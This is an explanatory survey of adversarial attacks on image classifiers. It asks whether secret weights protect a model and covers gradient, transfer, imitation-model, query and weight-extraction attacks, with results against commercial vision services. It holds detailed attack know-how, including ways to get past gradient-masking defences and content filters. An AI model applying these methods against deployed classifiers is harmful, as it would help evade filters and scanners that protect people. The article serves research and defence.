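# Does keeping model weights secret protect against adversarial attacks?

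## What is kept secret and how its protection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a classifier labels it a cat. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers got junk mail past a filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks that recognise images. Someone might use an adversarial example to get a malicious file past a virus scanner or an obscene picture past a content filter.

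A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A modest image classifier has about 11 million of them. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which takes a customer's input and returns the model's answer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) give two motives for the secrecy: the weights are a trade secret, and anyone who has them can easily make adversarial examples.

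Researchers dispute how much protection secret weights provide. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) calls attacks that need the weights unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard the weights closely. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists secret weights among the defences that have "proven inadequate on their own". The two papers can both be right, because secrecy rules out white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, but still allows black-box attacks, in which the attacker has at most the model's answers. The protection is therefore measured by how much an attacker loses by having to use a black-box attack instead of a white-box one.

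### What the weights give an attacker

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the most common kind applies to each pixel value separately. Digital images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each red, green or blue value by up to four levels. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes).

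Real attackers don't have to obey such a cap. Someone disguising malware, for example, only needs the program to keep running. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but they defend the cap as a well-defined test and argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

How to interpret a result also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and on ImageNet they are often the more informative test. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, though few people would call that a security failure.

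Within the budget, the attacker wants the change that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values, so trying combinations is hopeless. The weights offer a shortcut, because with them the attacker can calculate the gradient: for every value at once, whether raising it would increase the loss, and how steeply. The standard attack built on this is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

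$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the allowed set $x+S$. With a budget of 5/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 and has a positive gradient throughout goes to 102, then 104, then 106, which the projection pulls back to 105. The attacker repeats this update dozens of times for the whole image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this method as the standard benchmark attack.

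Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also turned the attack into a defence. In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

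In practice the developer runs projected gradient descent on the training images and trains the model on the results.

An attacker without $\theta$ cannot compute the target's gradient and has to find a substitute for it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights the attacker has, and then sends it to the target. A surrogate that the attacker trained on the target's answers is called an imitation model. In a query attack, the attacker works without a surrogate, sending altered inputs to the target and using the answers to work out which changes help. Changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step on an ImageNet picture, but later methods need far fewer. A hybrid attack uses surrogates to estimate which changes will help and corrects those estimates with the target's answers.

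### What else an owner can hide

Weights are only one part of what an attacker may know about a model. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and they doubt that anyone attacks with none of it. An attacker knows at least what the model is for. If it classifies images of animals, the attacker can infer that its training data are pictures of animals and its input features are pixels.

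The owner can also hide whether the model has a defence at all. Fenaux and colleagues tested this secret with nine transfer attacks on 181 models, and found that attackers do best using a defended surrogate against a defended target and an undefended surrogate against an undefended target. On CIFAR-10, choosing the wrong surrogate reduced the damage by about 49 percentage points on average against an undefended target, and by roughly 5 against a defended one. Keeping this secret therefore helps the owner, but probably only where a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, because an attacker with two tries can send one example made with each kind of surrogate.

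Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sort these possibilities along four axes.

| Axis | From least to most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | None; interactive | A malware writer who cannot reach the victim's scanner has none |
| Feedback | Label only; scores for the top few classes; scores for all classes | A face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match" |
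| Data quality | No overlap with the target's training distribution; partial; complete | Proprietary training data leaves the attacker with little or no overlap |
| Data quantity | Too little to train a useful surrogate; enough | A handful of face photographs is too little |

Pretrained public models don't fit neatly into either of the last two rows. An attacker who downloads one may have no data but still benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues therefore grade such an attacker by how closely the public model's training data resembles the target's.

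Researchers have studied some attack conditions more than others. Most transfer attacks in the survey assume the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's, so their results overstate what an attacker without such data could do. None assumes plentiful data that only partly overlaps with the target's, although anyone who can collect images from the internet is in roughly that position. Only one earlier attack was designed for an API that returns scores for just the top few classes, as many commercial services do. A published success rate is evidence about one combination of these conditions and may not predict the rate under a similar one.

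### The white-box/black-box gap

The protection that secret weights give is a difference between two attack success rates, where a success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. The white-box/black-box gap is the success rate with the weights minus the best known success rate without them, at the same perturbation budget:

$$G(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{white}}(\varepsilon) - \max_{a}\,\mathrm{ASR}_{a}(\varepsilon)$$

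where $a$ runs over the black-box attacks that the target's conditions of access permit.

In an invented example, an attacker has 1,000 photographs that a classifier labels correctly, an untargeted goal and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With the weights, projected gradient descent fools the classifier on 960 photographs. Without them, adversarial examples computed on one surrogate fool it on 410, examples computed on four surrogates together fool it on 700, and an attack using 1,000 queries per image fools it on 820. Keeping the weights secret therefore lowers the best attack's success rate from 96% to 82%, a gap of 14 percentage points. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack, rises from 4% to 18%. If the service blocks repeated queries, the best remaining attack uses four surrogates and succeeds on 70%, so the gap widens to 26 points.

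The definition uses "best known" because weak black-box attacks make the gap look too large. In the example above, someone who had tried only the single surrogate would have reported a gap of 55 points. Fenaux and colleagues report that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks had this problem because they used only undefended surrogates, which can understate the accuracy a target loses by a factor of up to 3.73. Suya and colleagues overturned one paper's claim to the best results by adding a surrogate model to the older attack it had beaten. They also object to comparing transfer attacks at an equal number of steps, because real attackers are limited by time, and some attacks can run many more steps in the same time and succeed more often.

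In their own experiment on top-class scores, they adapted a strong query attack to this kind of feedback and clearly beat the previous best, but the result was still weaker than an attack that sees only labels. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so more feedback should never make an attack weaker. The most likely explanation is that attacks for this setting are immature, which would make any gap measured with them too wide.

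Errors in the white-box figure have the opposite effect and can even make the gap negative. Some defences use gradient masking, which leaves the model as fragile as before but spoils its gradients, so that projected gradient descent moves in the wrong direction or stalls. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented as secure against white-box attackers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on spoiled gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original defence papers.

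One of their techniques shows how weak the protection was. Suppose a defence puts a cleaning step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, and $g$ returns nearly the same image but has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the whole system forwards as normal, then computes the gradient as if $g$ had returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to produce an adversarial image over many steps.

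In the invented case, such a cleaning step might cut the white-box attack from 960 successes to 150 while the query attack still succeeded 820 times. The gap would then be minus 67 points. That cannot be the true gap, because anyone who holds the weights can run the same query attack on a private copy of the model, unseen and without limit. Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign. The sensible conclusion is that the white-box rate is at least 82% and that nobody has yet attacked the model properly.

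### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on hiding how a system works. They usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. In the modern reading, everything about the system except the key may be public. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, add a qualification that people often omit. Hiding a design does help, since attackers must first work out what they are facing, but it is a mistake to make it the main protection.

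Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to adversarial examples in their 2019 guide. They wrote that testers should assume the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, even if the attacker lacks the weights. The guide covers only white-box tests because, they argued, a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not true.

They do allow the defender a small secret if it meets two conditions. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to learn anything about it. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

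Some researchers have tried to give a classifier a real key that meets these conditions. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) describes a line of defences that build a secret key into the model's structure, on the theory that an attacker without the key learns nothing useful. Attacks designed for the earlier version bypassed it. To counter them, the paper proposes using several secret keys and choosing among them at random at run time.

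### Weights compared with a cryptographic key

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare a network's secret weights to a cipher's secret key. Both the network and the cipher use their secret to turn an input into an output, and an attacker can try to recover the secret by sending chosen inputs. But cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to resist this attack, whereas developers design networks to be accurate.

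Model weights fall short as a secret key most clearly because they are hard to replace after a leak. A key for AES, the standard cipher, can be as short as 16 random bytes, and a new one costs practically nothing. New weights require training data, a search for good settings and an expensive training run. Training involves chance, so a second run gives different numbers, but the two models do much the same thing and tend to share their mistakes. The leaked weights would therefore probably remain a good surrogate for designing attacks on the new model.

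It is less clear whether weights can be kept secret from extraction, in which an attacker recovers them by querying the model. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attacked a common type of network that is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a line, the output changes slope wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the size of that change reveals the neuron's weights. With about three million queries and in less than an hour, they copied a network of 100,000 parameters to within $2^{-25}$ of the original's outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) extended the approach to a CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters. A later defence called TraintoDefend trains neurons to have similar weights, so that they switch together and their slope changes are harder to tell apart. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model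 Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on that defence.

The 2020 attack needed a known architecture and full numerical outputs at high precision. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) judge in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that such attacks do not carry over to the larger, lower-precision convolutional networks they studied. So weights fail the condition in the laboratory, but whether they fail it in most deployed models is an open question.

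Qaiss and colleagues tried another route, simulating an attacker who infers the weights from a chip's power consumption. With noise-free measurements, an AES key took fewer than ten recordings. An exact copy of even a simple network could take more than 150,000, so by this measure weights are much harder to steal than a key. But the attacker seldom needs an exact copy. A key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing, whereas 5,000 recordings gave a copy of an eight-layer network that matched the original's accuracy of about 84%. Partial copies were useful too: the more layers the attacker had recovered, the more often adversarial examples computed on the copy fooled the original. (Realistic noise changes the picture, with over ten million recordings for the first layer alone.)

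The most fundamental difference between weights and keys is that models trained for the same task carry information about each other, while one person's key reveals nothing about another's. The models share information because they learn similar things from similar public data. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different architectures and different training sets. An attacker may therefore not need the secret weights. Against ordinary classifiers, attacks that use public models and a few queries work nearly as well as attacks that use the weights, but against adversarially trained classifiers they remain much less effective.

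## Imitation models against commercial image services

The first practical attack on a remotely hosted neural network needed only the labels the network returned. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who has neither the weights nor a large labelled dataset, but can send images to a service and read the class it assigns. The attacker trains an imitation model on those labels and uses it to compute adversarial examples.

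### Training the imitation model

The attacker starts with a small seed set of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit for a service that reads handwriting, and picks a type of network that suits the task. Then the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Send every new image to the target and record its label.
2. Train the imitation model on all the images labelled so far.
3. Make one altered copy of each image and add the copies to the set.

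The imitation model determines how to alter each copy:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \left\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\right) : x \in S_k\right\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of images in round $k$, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for image $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the imitation model's score for that label with respect to each pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the target labels an image "7" and brightening a pixel would raise the imitation model's score for "7", that pixel goes from, say, 0.4 to 0.5 in the copy.

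The copies differ from the originals in directions that quickly change the imitation model's output, so the target's labels for them are informative. Labels for random noise were uninformative, and models trained on them failed to learn. The imitation model should have roughly the same decision boundaries (the surfaces where the label changes from one class to another) as the target, even if it is not very accurate.

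The set doubles every round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 queries after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues raised one imitation model's agreement with its target from 78% to 89% by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. They also reduced the number of queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 by copying only a random 400 images per round after the first three rounds, with some loss of agreement.

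The attack itself mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which is projected gradient descent with a single step the size of the whole perturbation budget.

### Results on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers on three commercial platforms: MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and the machine-learning services of Amazon and Google. They created the classifiers by uploading MNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and letting each service train a model on it, but they never saw the weights. The models correctly classified 92% to 95% of unaltered test digits.

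| Service | Queries | Misclassified, neural-network imitation | Misclassified, logistic-regression imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, 100 hand-drawn seeds | 6,400 | 78.7% | – |
| MetaMind, 150 MNIST seeds | 9,600 | 84.2% | – |
| Amazon | 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Amazon, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Google | 800 | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.2% | 92.1% |
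| Google, with both refinements | 2,000 | 91.6% | 97.7% |

Without the weights, the researchers could not run a white-box attack for comparison. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the gap between white-box and black-box success rates at this budget was at most 16 points for MetaMind and about 3 for Amazon and Google, so secrecy gave these models little protection.

The three models were easy targets, though, and none was a product that customers relied on. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77/255, while RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for photographs. Digits stay legible after such a large change because they are nearly black and white. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and all three models had only ten classes.

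In a harder test, the researchers trained their own classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign and attacked it the same way. At the same budget, the classifier mislabeled 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples. The least accurate of the three imitation models was 60% accurate, against 71% for the other two, but its examples transferred at least as well. The type of imitation model also seems to matter fairly little. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regressions both worked as imitations of every kind of classifier tested except decision trees.

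Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method. When they trained with perturbations of size 0.15 and attacked with 0.3, the white-box attack succeeded on 10% of digits and the imitation model on 39%. They attributed this negative gap to gradient masking. When they trained with 0.3, the two attacks succeeded on only 0.9% and 1.3%. Imitation gets around a defence that only hides the gradient, but here it rarely succeeded against a model trained to resist larger changes.

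### Why the attacks transfer

The imitation models were poor copies. The one built from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples made with it. Something other than close copying must explain the attack's success.

Attacks transfer between models partly because models trained for the same task have decision boundaries in nearly the same places. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an image of a digit has to move before a network classifies it differently, using straight-line distance with each pixel as one coordinate. In the adversarial direction, the average distance was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attack moved images by 5, so it usually crossed both boundaries. Even when the second network was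 adversarially trained, the boundaries were only 0.63 apart.

They also found many adversarial directions. Around an average digit, 44 mutually perpendicular directions fooled one simple network, and about 25 of those also fooled another. For two convolutional networks, the type more often used for images, the numbers fell to 15 and 2, so the overlap can be much smaller.

A second line of explanation concerns gradients. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss rises by approximately

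$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L_T(x)$$

An attacker who computes $\delta$ from a surrogate therefore does better the more closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two gradients pixel by pixel and found them strongly correlated, mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is. The correlation increased with more rounds of training. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that, in an experiment on telling 8s from 9s, the perturbations computed on two models were more alike when the models' gradients were better aligned.

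The evidence from larger models is less clear. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost perpendicular, although their decision boundaries align well and untargeted attacks transfer between them. These findings are compatible if attacks can transfer when the gradients are only weakly aligned. Suppose the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign for 55% of pixel values and opposite signs for 45%, and all their components are equally large. The surrogate's perturbation then raises the target's loss by a tenth as much as a white-box perturbation of the same size. Undefended classifiers are so fragile that this may be enough to fool them, particularly if the attack is allowed a large perturbation.

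Neither account explains why separately trained models end up alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the class well, but people do not notice them and a small change can reverse them. Any model trained for accuracy will pick them up, so a perturbation that reverses them misleads many models at once. As evidence, the paper reports that such patterns can account for much of a network's accuracy on standard image sets, and that perturbations aimed at them transfer between models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these patterns are less alien than this suggests, because they rest on the same underlying patterns as features that are harder to reverse.

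The more recent *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that perturbations of the image itself worked about as well on other classifiers as on the one used to compute them, while perturbations of a classifier's internal layers worked much less well on other classifiers than on that one. This fits the idea that models respond to the same things in the input but represent them differently inside.

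Attacks do not always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though both were vulnerable to attack. So a model that is easy to attack with its weights could, in principle, be hard to attack without them.

### Tests on working services

Liu and colleagues were early to attack a commercial service whose training data they had not supplied. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, disclosed neither its model nor its data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Liu and colleagues computed their adversarial examples on public models instead of training an imitation model. Clarifai returned the intended label for 2% of the targeted examples computed on a single public network and 18% of those computed on several networks together.

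Six years later, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large test, reported in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, against Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. For each task, they altered the same 200 photographs in every setting, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. They could change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the brightness range (about 26/255), which leaves faintly visible noise.

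Success was hard to judge because each service returns several labels at once, drawn from its own vocabulary. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence and "Baseball" with 78.9%. For each class, Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels from each service that counted as correct, and they ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They warn against ranking the services by the results because there were few classes and the thresholds differed.

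| Service | Misclassified, average over settings | Returned the surrogate's wrong label | Misclassified under selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages are the rates an attacker would expect from picking a setting at random. Using the fast gradient sign method instead of the study's baseline attack added about seven percentage points. On faces, the average rates ranged from about 3% to 12%.

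The last column gives the strongest reason to doubt that these numbers show shared weaknesses. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate made a mistake. This method uses no gradients, yet it beat the average gradient attack on all four services. They conclude that the total size of the change across the pixels matters more than the cap on each pixel. The result may also mean that many of the errors at this budget occur simply because the changes degrade the image. Papernot and colleagues, whose budget was three times as large, did not report a comparison with random noise.

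Several laboratory findings failed to hold on the services:

- Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. For recognising objects, three ResNets (a common family of image networks) of different depths did about equally well. Among four networks of the VGG family, the one with 16 layers beat both shallower and deeper ones by about eight points.
- Earlier work had found that VGG surrogates transferred well to everything and other families hardly at all. No family stood out here.
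- Attackers had been advised to push the surrogate's raw score for the wrong class far above the runner-up. This did not reliably help, though a wide gap between the two *probabilities* did go with success.

Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but it lowered untargeted success on objects by about two points while raising targeted success by about the same amount. Because greater accuracy should have made the surrogates more like the services, Mao and colleagues take this mixed result as a sign that "similarity" between models is too vague to predict transfer.

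Other findings carried over at least partly. Targeted attacks were hard, though less so than earlier work had suggested. Single-step attacks did better than their iterative versions, even though iterative attacks are stronger when the attacker has the weights. A likely reason, given in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), is that the surrogate's gradient increasingly diverges from the target's after the first few steps, so later steps mostly exploit quirks of the surrogate.

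The gap between the 6–23% here and the 79–98% of 2016 doesn't show that real services are far safer, because too much changed between the two studies. Mao and colleagues attacked more complex models with a smaller budget, left the attack settings untuned, and used mostly old algorithms. Instead of imitation models, they used surrogates trained on roughly 5,000 public photographs.

Newer algorithms are much stronger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions, with a budget of 16/255. With one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the basic iterative attack fooled Inception-v3, another standard network, on 18% of images, the single-step attack on 33%, and a newer iterative attack called GRA on 82%. Against a vision transformer, a network with a very different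 design, the three rates were 8%, 12% and 46%. Single-step attacks therefore seem to have an advantage only over older iterative attacks, and the 2022 figures probably understate what a transfer attack could do to those services. Wang and colleagues tested downloaded models, so we can only guess how much of the improvement would carry over to commercial services.

Working services also process images before classifying them. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial examples survive JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. They tried four query attacks and found that between 1% and 19% of the examples, depending on the attack, kept essentially their full effect. Their own attack, designed with compression in mind, did best. The target was a ResNet on the researchers' own machines, not a working service.

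### Contract And Conquer

None of these attacks is guaranteed to succeed on a particular image. In *Contract And Conquer*, a March 2026 preprint, Chistyakova and Pautov try to provide such a guarantee by training a new imitation model for each image and narrowing the search after each failed attempt.

The attacker first obtains the target's labels for the photograph $x$ and about 300 similar images, and trains a small network to reproduce them. A white-box attack on this network produces a candidate adversarial image $z_1$, which the attacker sends to the target. If the target still classifies $z_1$ correctly, the attacker adds $z_1$ and its label to the training set, retrains the network, and looks for a new candidate close to $z_1$. The search region shrinks every round, so the distance between successive candidates is at most $t$ times the previous distance. The experiments used $t = 0.99$.

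The guarantee needs three assumptions. The imitation model must reproduce every label it has been given with a margin of confidence greater than $m$ (half the difference between its top score and the next). Its scores must not change faster than some rate $\gamma$ as the image changes. And the white-box attack must succeed on the imitation model in every round, inside the shrinking region. The attacker then fools the target no later than the first round $k$ for which

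$$t^{k}\,\varepsilon \le \frac{m}{\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The proof is short. Eventually two successive candidates are so close together that the imitation model must give them the same label. The newer candidate fools the imitation model, so that label is wrong. But the imitation model learned its label for the older candidate from the target, so the target must have got the older candidate wrong.

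The guarantee depends mostly on the third assumption. If the target classifies every image within the budget correctly, no adversarial example exists, so one of the assumptions must fail, most likely because the attacker can no longer fool the imitation model. The attacker cannot know beforehand whether the assumptions will hold, so the guarantee does not show in advance that a given model is vulnerable.

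The bound can also be loose. The paper gives no values for $m$ or $\gamma$, but if a change of 4/255 can swing the imitation model's score from nearly 1 to nearly 0, as it can in ordinary classifiers, then $\gamma$ is at least 64. With a margin of 0.1 and the paper's starting budget of 0.125, the guarantee takes effect only after about 440 rounds on top of the 300 initial labels, whereas the experiments stopped at 500 queries in total.

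Within that limit, the attack succeeded on all 100 test images for each target. The targets were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer without defences, which the researchers ran themselves. The attack used about 490 queries per ImageNet picture, partly because it uses any queries left after a success to look for a smaller change. Even so, with label-only feedback, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 39/255 for the ResNet and 42/255 for the transformer, about ten times RobustBench's budget. Both averages exceed the stated starting budget of 0.125 (32/255), so at least some of the examples lie outside the region the lemma covers. An older query attack, GeoDA, also succeeded every time, with changes about 15% to 18% larger.

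Contract And Conquer also needs more queries than the 2016 method when it attacks many images. Papernot and colleagues queried their target for 6,400 labels once and could then attack any number of digits without further training queries. Contract And Conquer uses 490 queries per image, so its total passes 6,400 at the fourteenth image, and it retrains its imitation model after every failed attempt.

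## Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker can also work without a surrogate, using only queries to make up for not having the gradient. Secret weights then protect a model only to the extent that those queries are slow or expensive. For undefended image classifiers, researchers have reduced the number of queries needed from millions to a few hundred, provided the service returns confidence scores and the attacker will accept any wrong answer.

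### Estimating the gradient

The obvious substitute for a gradient is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, computes the loss from the returned scores, then lowers the value by $h$ and does the same:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only value $i$. Each value takes two queries, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step, so forty steps would take about 12 million queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives the price of Google's image-labelling service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the attack would cost about $18,000 per picture.

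Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made this affordable by changing all the pixel values at once. Their attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise $u_i$ to the whole image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two losses. The difference gives the slope of the loss in that one direction. After $n$ patterns, the attacker adds them up, each weighted by its slope:

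$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With enough patterns the sum approaches the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used 50, so an estimate cost 100 queries instead of several hundred thousand.

An estimate from 50 patterns is very rough. The target, Inception v3, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 color values, so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about $\sqrt{50/268{,}203} \approx 0.014$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The attack still works, probably for the same reason that transfer attacks work with poorly aligned gradients. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target class and a budget of 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255). The median number of queries was 11,550,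 or about 115 gradient estimates.

Guo and colleagues dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction and adds a small step along it. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it tries subtracting the step instead. On a ResNet-50, one of the two choices lowered the probability for 73% of directions that changed a single pixel's colour, and for 98% of directions made of smooth, low-frequency waves. So most directions are useful, and finding the steepest one matters less than one might expect. SimBA with waves fooled the ResNet-50 on 97.8% of images, using 1,283 queries on average. The average change, if spread evenly over the picture, would be roughly 2/255 per pixel value. (This was an untargeted attack, so it isn't comparable with the 11,550 above.)

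### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, went further with random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s. The attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if it helps and discards it if it doesn't. The method depends on which changes the attacker proposes:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full budget, at random.
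2. Choose a square at a random position and reset each colour channel inside it to the full budget, up or down.
3. Query the target. If the correct class's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, keep the square, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels by the end of a 10,000-query run. Throughout the run, the attack keeps every pixel value changed by the maximum allowed, unless the value reaches black or white first.

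Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image through small square windows. Suppose the windows are 3 × 3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 × 6 square fills 16 windows, while a 3 × 12 strip fills only 10, and scattered pixels may fill none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels at random took 401 queries on average, changing squares took 153, and changing squares with a single shift per colour channel took 73. All three versions fooled the network on every image, so squares reduced the number of queries but weren't necessary for the attack to succeed.

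With a budget of 0.05, the median number of queries needed to fool a VGG network was one, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. Like the success of Mao and colleagues' random noise, this suggests that untargeted attacks with a budget of this size are too easy to be very informative.

The results at 4/255, the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, are more informative. At that budget, the Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of the images, VGG on 99.5% and Inception v3 on 94.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 652, 424 and 1,013 queries, respectively. Access to the weights could therefore raise these success rates by at most 0.3, 0.5 and 5.4 percentage points. At Google's 2019 price, a successful attack on ResNet-50 would cost about a dollar on average.

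The Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also exposes defences that only spoil the gradient. One such defence averaged a network's outputs over random points around the input. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255 was 76.1% under projected gradient descent but 0.4% under the Square Attack. These figures would put the gap at about minus 76 points, an example of the error that gradient masking causes. Query attacks do not succeed as easily against classifiers that adversarial training has made robust.

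### When the service returns less

Many services return only the top few class scores, or only labels. As Suya and colleagues point out, a short list of scores barely hinders an untargeted attack. Most such attacks need only the correct class's score, and that class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds.

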